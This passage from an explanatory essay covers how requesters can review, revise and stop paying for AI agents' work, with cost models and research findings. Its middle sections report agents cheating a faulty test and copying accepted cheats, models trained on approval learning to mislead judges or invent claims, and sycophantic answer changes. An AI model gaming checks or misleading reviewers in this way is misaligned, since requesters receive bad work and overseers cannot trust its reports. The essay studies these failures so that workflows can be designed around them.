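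The matching sum discourages frivolous challenges, but it also discourages a requester who is right and can't easily prove it. The company would be less willing to stake $30 on a claim that the regulation section is shallow than on a claim that the price table is missing, because the panel might disagree about what counts as shallow. Fees have a similar effect. A dispute on Moltlaunch costs 15%, or $15 for the market report, so a requester with a small complaint may do better not to file one.

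### Asking for more than the job included

A requester can also exploit an agent without rejecting anything. On Moltlaunch, the bicycle company could ask for a section on Sweden, then one on Norway, and withhold payment until it got both. Every revision request is free and resets the timer. One sample message in Moltlaunch's instructions reads "Can you also add unit tests?" The tests may be part of the job or a free extra, depending on what the parties agreed. The agent can open a dispute, but it may then have to pay a fee and wait for an administrator.

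Capping the number of revision rounds helps limit requests for extra work, but it also cuts off agents that would have finished the job with one more revision. Written acceptance criteria help both sides tell whether a request is for a missing part of the job or for new work. If the brief covers only Denmark and the requester asks for Sweden too, the agent can point to the brief and quote a price for the addition.

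Acceptance criteria have to be achievable. *The Acceptance Criteria Problem*, a post on Dealwork.ai's blog, blames impossible criteria for many stalled contracts. In one example, the requester wants an article published on the website Medium, but the agent has no account there. It can write the article but can't supply the link, so the money stays in escrow. In another, the requester asks for a review of the company's first quarter without supplying any data, and the agent may invent figures. The post offers no data for its claim that impossible criteria are the most common cause of trouble, but the examples are plausible.

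Its remedy is criteria the agent can verify, such as a file with named columns and every row filled in. These criteria make disputes easier to settle but, like the UpBench criteria, give an agent no financial reason to avoid shallow work. For the market report, payment should therefore also depend on criterion 9, which requires evidence for every conclusion, even though it is harder to check.

Agents may also be poor at defending sound work. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can treat a question about its answer as evidence that the answer was wrong. If a manager objects to a correct sales figure, the agent may replace it with an incorrect one. A requester can reduce this risk by asking the agent to check the source and keep the figure if it is right.

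### Barring the rejected agent from revising

Squad, a system for coordinating a team of coding agents, has no payments but an unusually strict rule on revision. Under its *Reviewer Rejection Protocol*, when a reviewer rejects an agent's work, that agent can't revise it. The coordinator must give the job to another agent or ask the user for help. If every suitable agent has failed, the user can fix the work, close the job or let one of the agents try again with better instructions. The barred agents can still work on other jobs.

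The rule is meant to stop an agent from submitting one failed fix after another. On a marketplace, a similar rule would also remove the incentive to submit low-effort work and wait for objections, because the first agent would get no second attempt.

It is less clear whether the lockout produces better revisions, and the protocol gives no results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a separate reviser did less damage to content but didn't protect the citations, and in other studies many agents repaired their own work well. A new agent also has to learn the job from the beginning, and if it runs on the same model as the first, it may miss the same problems. A lockout after a second failed revision might keep most of the benefit and waste less work.

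### Floods of poor submissions

The rules so far cover one agent doing one job. AI also lets operators cheaply submit hundreds of poor pieces of work in the hope that a few will pass, and each one takes a reviewer's time. Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, have this problem because anyone can submit and only valid reports earn money. An operator who can produce a report for a few cents loses almost nothing when a reviewer rejects it.

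Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes for other companies, describes a growing number of speculative reports that delay the checking of genuine ones. Many came from new accounts, or from people who used several accounts to get around bans. The company introduced four measures:

- It bans accounts that mass-produce submissions or send at least ten invalid reports.
- It verifies people's identity before they can submit to the programmes it manages.
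- It limits how many unprocessed reports an account with a poor record can have at once.
- It requires a test that the submitter is human.

Identity checks support the bans, since a banned person could otherwise open another account. The limit on unprocessed reports does more to protect reviewers' time, because it reduces the number of poor reports they receive. It also spares people with good records. The measures mainly burden newcomers and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous, although Bugcrowd leaves some unpaid programmes open without identity checks. Bugcrowd hasn't published figures on how well the measures work.

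A stake would discourage mass submission more directly. With a $10 stake on each report, an operator who sent 100 bad reports would lose $1,000. But a stake excludes skilled people who can't afford it, and it makes those who pay it depend on the reviewer's fairness. Claw Earn combines stakes with a $100 limit on the jobs that a new worker can start without the requester's approval.

Bugcrowd also noticed people using its feedback to train AI systems. Detailed feedback helps an honest worker correct a report, but it also shows a mass submitter what the reviewer checks. Requesters who receive hundreds of unsolicited reports may reasonably give short replies to unknown senders and save detailed feedback for work they commissioned.

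### Cheating that survives rejection

Rejection can also fail when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents imitate a teammate that cheats to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models, though most ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. A correct program would fail that test, and the instructions forbade getting around it, so any agent that passed it had broken the rules. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault.

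Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the team that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. When given this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. The two groups also differed in whether the agents belonged to a team, but the result suggests that agents pay close attention to how they will be judged.

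When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer accept or reject submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. That is far below the rate after an accepted cheat, so rejection probably reduced copying, though it didn't come close to stopping it.

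One likely reason is that the rejected work still contained a useful method. Every correct program failed the faulty test, but other agents could see from the teammate's program how to pass it. They could also see from the label that the reviewer disapproved, but this didn't prevent them from copying the method.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen cheating accepted did it again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent after a case of cheating may therefore help, provided it doesn't receive the whole earlier conversation.

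Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment where an honest teammate warned agents about a cheat, 20% cheated when it was unmarked and 82% cheated when the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating by the last round when the honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a requester can't assume that models from the same company will behave alike.

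Every task was a programming problem with a fault that made it impossible to solve honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The percentages therefore don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A requester might create similar pressure by accident, for instance by demanding a figure that no public source contains.

The results give a team like Squad's reason to be careful when a second agent takes over rejected work. If the first agent's report was honest but thin, the second agent should see it so that it can keep the good parts. If the first agent broke the rules, it seems safer to pass on only the brief and the reviewer's reasons. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the copying.

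### Training on approval

The agents in Vaid's experiments responded to rules they could read. Developers can also give a model a preference for approval by training it on people's judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If the judges miss errors, the model may learn to hide errors rather than avoid them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Automatic judges designed to imitate human judges supplied the training signal. After training, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

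After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14 percentage points, and the share of answers they approved rose by 6 or 9 points, depending on the automatic judge. Correctness barely changed. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% with one automatic judge and from 47% to 70% with the other. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18 points.

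In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. The automatic judges for the question-answering task never saw the passages, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The software also cut the passages so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the model didn't have enough information to answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

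When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that human judges often lack time to check long sources, so a judge without the passage is realistic.

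The original results are weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading, because the set-up left the model little else to learn. But a manager who accepts reports without opening their sources is in much the same position as those automatic judges. An operator who trained an agent on that manager's decisions would also be rewarding plausibility.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, they became more persuasive, but they also went from inventing about one claim per conversation to more than six. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences can teach a model to agree even when they are wrong.

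## How many rounds to allow and what they cost

Marketplaces differ widely in how many rounds of revision they allow, from none under ERC-8183 to no limit on Moltlaunch. A simple model shows what a requester gains and loses with each extra round.

### A model of repeated review

Suppose the bicycle company again orders 100 country reports. A share q of the first submissions is adequate. In every round, the manager rejects a deficient report with probability d and an adequate one with probability f. A revision fixes a deficient report with probability r and makes an adequate one deficient with probability b. Both r and b apply to whole reports rather than single criteria.

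If Aₜ adequate and Dₜ deficient reports arrive in round t, the manager accepts (1 − f)Aₜ adequate and (1 − d)Dₜ deficient ones, and returns the rest. After revision, the next round starts with:

Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − b) f Aₜ + r d Dₜ

Dₜ₊₁ = b f Aₜ + (1 − r) d Dₜ

This example uses the invented values q = 0.4, d = 0.8, f = 0.05, r = 0.25 and b = 0.2. In the first round, the manager reviews 100 reports, accepts 38 adequate and 12 deficient ones, and returns 2 adequate and 48 deficient ones. The agent repairs 12 of the 48 deficient reports. The fractions in the table are averages over many such orders.

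| Round | Adequate submitted | Deficient submitted | Adequate accepted so far | Deficient accepted so far | Deficient share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 24% |
| 2 | 13.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 | 19.3 | 27% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 58.4 | 23.7 | 29% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 62.8 | 26.3 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 65.5 | 27.9 | 30% |

The second round gives the company 13 more good reports, but it also raises the share of accepted reports that are deficient. The manager reviews as carefully as before, but only 27% of the resubmissions are adequate, compared with 40% of the first submissions. As a result, 36% of the reports accepted in the second round are deficient. To keep the deficient share of all accepted reports at 24%, the agent would have to repair 38% of the deficient reports it gets back.

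The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the manager still has a 20% chance of missing an unrepaired defect, since the manager has already found it once and should know where to look. If the manager caught every unrepaired report in the second round, the deficient share would fall to 19%. A manager who rechecks each named defect will get only part of that benefit, because a revision can also break something that nobody is checking.

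### Better inspection or better revision

The next table varies d and r and leaves the other values alone. It shows the totals after two rounds.

| Detection (d) | Repair (r) | Adequate accepted | Deficient accepted | Deficient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 54 | 38 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 51 | 19 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 62 | 17 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 52 | 10 | 16% |
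| 0.9 | 0.5 | 65 | 9 | 12% |

The number of bad reports a company ends up using depends mostly on detection, while repair mostly affects how many good ones it gets. A company that would lose a lot by acting on a bad report should therefore spend on inspection first. If the manager catches only half the deficient reports, roughly what people managed in the experiments, 31% of accepted reports would be deficient even if the agent repaired every report it got back, because the 30 bad reports accepted in the first round are never returned to it.

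The spoiling rate b hardly matters here, because the manager returns only two adequate reports. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 loses the company less than one good report. Damage during revision matters mainly through r, when a nearly right report comes back with a new fault.

### Stubborn cases

Real tasks don't fit the model's assumptions that every deficient report has the same chance of repair and that each round is independent of the last. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work, and its best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 68% of tasks on a single run. If every task had that chance on every run, about 3% would fail three times in a row, but 16% of the 94 tasks with three scored runs failed all three. These runs were fresh attempts without feedback, so feedback from a good reviewer might have helped the agent solve some of the failed tasks.

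Complete feedback doesn't remove the problem either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet conditions that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. Average success ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best models have almost solved tasks of this kind. On tasks about the choice and position of words, most improvement came early and many models then levelled off. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word, and runs that did so were much less likely to recover.

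Later revisions repair a smaller share of reports when some can't be fixed. Suppose, in the same example, that half the deficient reports have a 50% chance of repair at each revision and the other half have none, perhaps because the figures aren't public. The average repair rate on the first revision is still 25%. As fixable reports are repaired, the unfixable ones make up more of the remainder, so the rate falls to 17% on the second revision and 10% on the third. The third round now adds about five good reports and five deficient ones, compared with seven and four in the simple model.

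### What a round has to be worth

Yi and colleagues' paper on the Upwork jobs includes a formula for choosing between a cheap method and a more reliable one. If a finished job is worth V, a method with success rate s and cost c has an expected net value of sV − c. The two methods are equally good when

V* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate)

Above V*, the more reliable method is better. Yi and colleagues conclude that an agent alone suits low-value work, an agent with human feedback suits medium-value work, and a person suits the most valuable work. They describe their thresholds as approximate.

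Their results for GPT-5 can serve as an example if we invent some prices, say $15 for a 20-minute review and $1 for a revision by the agent. The first inspection of all 322 jobs costs $4,830. Revising and reinspecting the 237 jobs that the agent retried costs another $3,792. The company has spent $8,622, or $26.78 a job, to complete 45 more jobs, a gain of 14 percentage points. V* is therefore about $192. Few of the jobs had budgets above $200, so at these prices the loop would rarely pay for itself through repairs.

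Leaving the first inspection out of the calculation would wrongly cut V* to $84 in the example. The mistake is easy to make because that inspection changes nothing when the work is good.

The middle range, where the loop is the best choice, can also disappear. If a person costs $100 per job and succeeds 95% of the time, the agent alone is best for jobs worth less than about $131, and the person is best above that. The loop is the best choice for some jobs only if the person costs more than about $146.

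But the formula values a failed job at zero, although a bad deliverable can do harm if someone uses it. GPT-5 failed 259 of the 322 jobs on its first attempt. If the reviewer catches all of these failures, the first inspection pays for itself if each one would have cost the company more than $19, even if the agent repairs none of them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measures defects by the minutes needed to deal with them later. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

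### The time that inspection takes

On longer jobs, inspection alone can use up much of the time saved. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human work on 220 professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version for the first time. Lijo notes that this review time limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if every deliverable is good. Better models can't raise that limit unless their work is also quicker to check.

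Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time for an expert who tries the model and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. With M for the model's time, R for review, H for the expert's own work and w for the chance of success, one try takes on average

M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5's deliverable beat the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert instead keeps retrying the model until it succeeds, the average is the time to run and review one attempt divided by the win rate, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, retrying until success takes more than twice as long as doing the task by hand.

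By this arithmetic, another try saves time only if its chance of success is above (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. Agents repaired 18% to 23% of Upwork jobs, which is below 28%, but those reviews took about 20 minutes, so the threshold for them would be different.

The estimate of 1.39 could be wrong in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts would probably improve their prompts and review faster with each try. But the estimate also applies the average success rate of 39% to every task, including those GPT-5 is likely to keep failing. If GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and never on the rest, retrying would not help.

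### Revise, start afresh, reassign or finish by hand

After a failed submission, the manager has four options and can compare them by dividing the cost of one more attempt by its chance of success. At $30 an attempt and a 25% chance, each success costs $120 on average.

Revision is usually the best first choice if the manager can name the defects. In the experiments by Yen and colleagues, precise feedback beat fresh attempts by a wide margin. Weak models, however, can do better with fresh attempts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small coding models up to eight retries. The smallest solved 75% of tasks when it started afresh each time and 69% when it was shown its failed program and the test results. Models that were shown their old program submitted a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. The disadvantage of showing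 models their old program shrank as their first attempts improved, and it almost disappeared in the largest model tested, which is still tiny by current standards. The danger of revision is therefore that the model gets stuck on a bad first attempt. A report with one weak section is worth revising, but one that rests on the wrong sources may not be.

An agent that starts afresh can still use its earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a coding agent that restarts without the old conversation but can inspect, adopt or discard the earlier edits, which worked better than restarting with nothing. The manager can also improve the brief, and should add any comment that keeps recurring. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), agents that act by writing short programs had up to six attempts at each of 700 tasks. They eventually solved 73% with plain fresh attempts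 and 90% when fixed guidance came with each retry. Giving them guidance from the start raised success on the first attempt from 19% to 37%, though that test also changed other wording in the prompt.

Apache Airflow, by contrast, discards the feedback when a reviewer rejects the output for good or the rounds run out. Any retry then begins with a new first output.

A restart is wasteful when the old work was sound and only the requirements have changed. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), restarting after a change of instructions gave about the same quality as a selective revision but threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

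Giving the work to another agent helps if the other agent is good at revising. In the word-count tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B finished 76% of its own drafts and 81% to 85% of drafts by three other models. Those models finished only 8% to 25% of their own drafts and 13% to 34% of Llama's.

A second model can also improve written work without being told what is wrong with it. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a second model received the request, the record of the work and the agent's reply, and rewrote the reply once. The share of failing replies fell from 52% to 36%. Human annotators also found fewer failures, without knowing which version they were reading. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had models review and correct audit documents that other models had prepared. Average scores rose for every reviewing model, but some documents got worse, so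 the manager still has to inspect the result.

Having a person finish the job costs the most per attempt but is the most likely to work when the agent keeps failing. It may cost less than the GDPval formula suggests, because the formula is based on an expert starting from scratch. When other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version, their most common verdict was "acceptable but weaker", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. A person can often keep most of a draft and redo only the part the agent couldn't do, such as phoning a Danish retailer.

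### Reviewers who tire or stop looking

Extra rounds also make more work for the reviewer, and the model doesn't account for reviewers becoming less careful as they do more inspections. If the manager's detection rate dropped from 80% to 60% in the second round, 34% of accepted reports would be deficient instead of 27%.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such a decline among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. The reviewers' average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.6% in the later half. The researchers also report a rise from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews done with the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth done with the most, but the busiest reviewers may dominate the last tenth. Comments per review fell by 22% on the same comparison.

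The agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't measure code quality. They found that approval of human work in the same projects fell over the period, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. But this doesn't tell us whether reviewers had good reason to trust the agents or were careless. The drop in comments fits carelessness slightly better, though good code also needs fewer comments.

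A related study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a steady upward drift in approval, but not the decline in the language of comments that its researchers expected. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges who compared human and AI-assisted writing got neither better nor worse during a single session. That is only mildly reassuring about fatigue, because choosing between two short texts is easier to keep up than checking the sources of a long report.

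A company can measure the problem in its own reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The planted errors give a direct but rough estimate of d. If a manager catches 16 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The planted errors should also include one or two thin sections, since a manager who catches every swapped digit may still pass shallow work.

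AI reviewers can check too little when they are told that a drafter makes fewer errors than it does. Lijo had a model check briefs that another model had drafted, each with nine figures. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

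### Inspecting only a sample

Manufacturers have long reduced inspection costs by checking only a sample of each batch. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used this method on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. In the simplest version, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch of N and rejects the batch if more than c are defective.

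Rejection usually means inspecting the whole batch and replacing the bad items. In that case, as NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* explains, the share of defects that remains in the long run is

pₐ p (N − n) / N

where p is the share of defective items and pₐ is the chance that the batch passes. Suppose the company orders 100 short product descriptions, 5 of them deficient, and the manager reads 10 and accepts the batch if all 10 are fine. The batch passes 58% of the time, and 2.6% of the descriptions remain deficient on average. This assumes a perfect inspector. If the manager notices only half the defects, the batch passes 77% of the time.

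Sampling is no use for the country reports. Because 60% of them are deficient, a sample of ten would almost never pass, and the manager would end up reading them all.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed inspecting every item if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspecting none (described in Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). If inspecting a report costs $30 and accepting a bad one costs $600, the threshold is 5%. If the reviewer misses a fifth of the defects, each inspection prevents less loss on average, so the threshold rises to about 6%.

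It is hard to confirm that an agent's defect rate is that low. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, and a reviewer would have to inspect 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. A small sample can still reveal an agent that fails often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, but only a 58% chance if it is 5%.

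Factories adjust the amount of inspection to recent results. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, set out the rules in an American military standard. An inspector may check fewer items after accepting ten batches in a row, if some other conditions hold, and must apply a stricter limit after rejecting two of the last five. Brown and Rutemiller also point out that if the defect rate never changes, the rejected batches are no worse than the accepted ones. The purpose of sampling is to catch a sudden change. A new version of the model is the obvious example for a company that uses AI agents, so the company should return to full inspection after each update.

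A manager can also sample within a single deliverable. If 5 of a report's 50 figures are wrong, a manager who checks 10 at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one error, and can then ask the agent to recheck all 50. Sampling works less well for detecting shallow analysis, which the manager can often judge only by reading the whole argument.

### When to stop

The rules below follow from the arithmetic in this section, but no experiment has tested them as a set. In the formulas, k is the cost of one more round (including inspection), H is the cost of having a person do the job, and p is the chance that the next version will be adequate.

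1. Allow another round only if p is greater than k/H. If a round costs $60 and a person costs $400, the threshold is 15%.
2. If accepting a bad report would cost a larger amount L, allow another round only if k < p(1 − f)H − (1 − p)(1 − d)(L − H). With the prices above and p = 0.25, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the round is worth its cost only if L is below about $633.
3. Lower p after each failed revision. In the example with stubborn cases, p goes from 25% to 17% to 10%, so under the first rule the manager should allow two revisions and then hand the job to a person. Some agents improve later than others, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the tests by Yen and colleagues, so the company should estimate p from its own records for each agent.
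4. Stop early if the new version repeats an earlier draft or fixes none of the named defects.
5. If too many bad reports are getting through, improve the inspection before adding rounds.
6. Keep every version, and use the best one instead of the latest.

*ControlScope* (2026) gives an example of how the last rule can help. In two failed runs of a file-sorting task, an agent kept replacing its own plan. When the researchers ran each replacement plan without further changes, 49 of 71 from one run and 46 of 62 from the other completed the task. Over 20 new runs, though, keeping the existing plan succeeded 13 times and continual revision 14 times, so saving old versions is an easy precaution but won't fix most failures.
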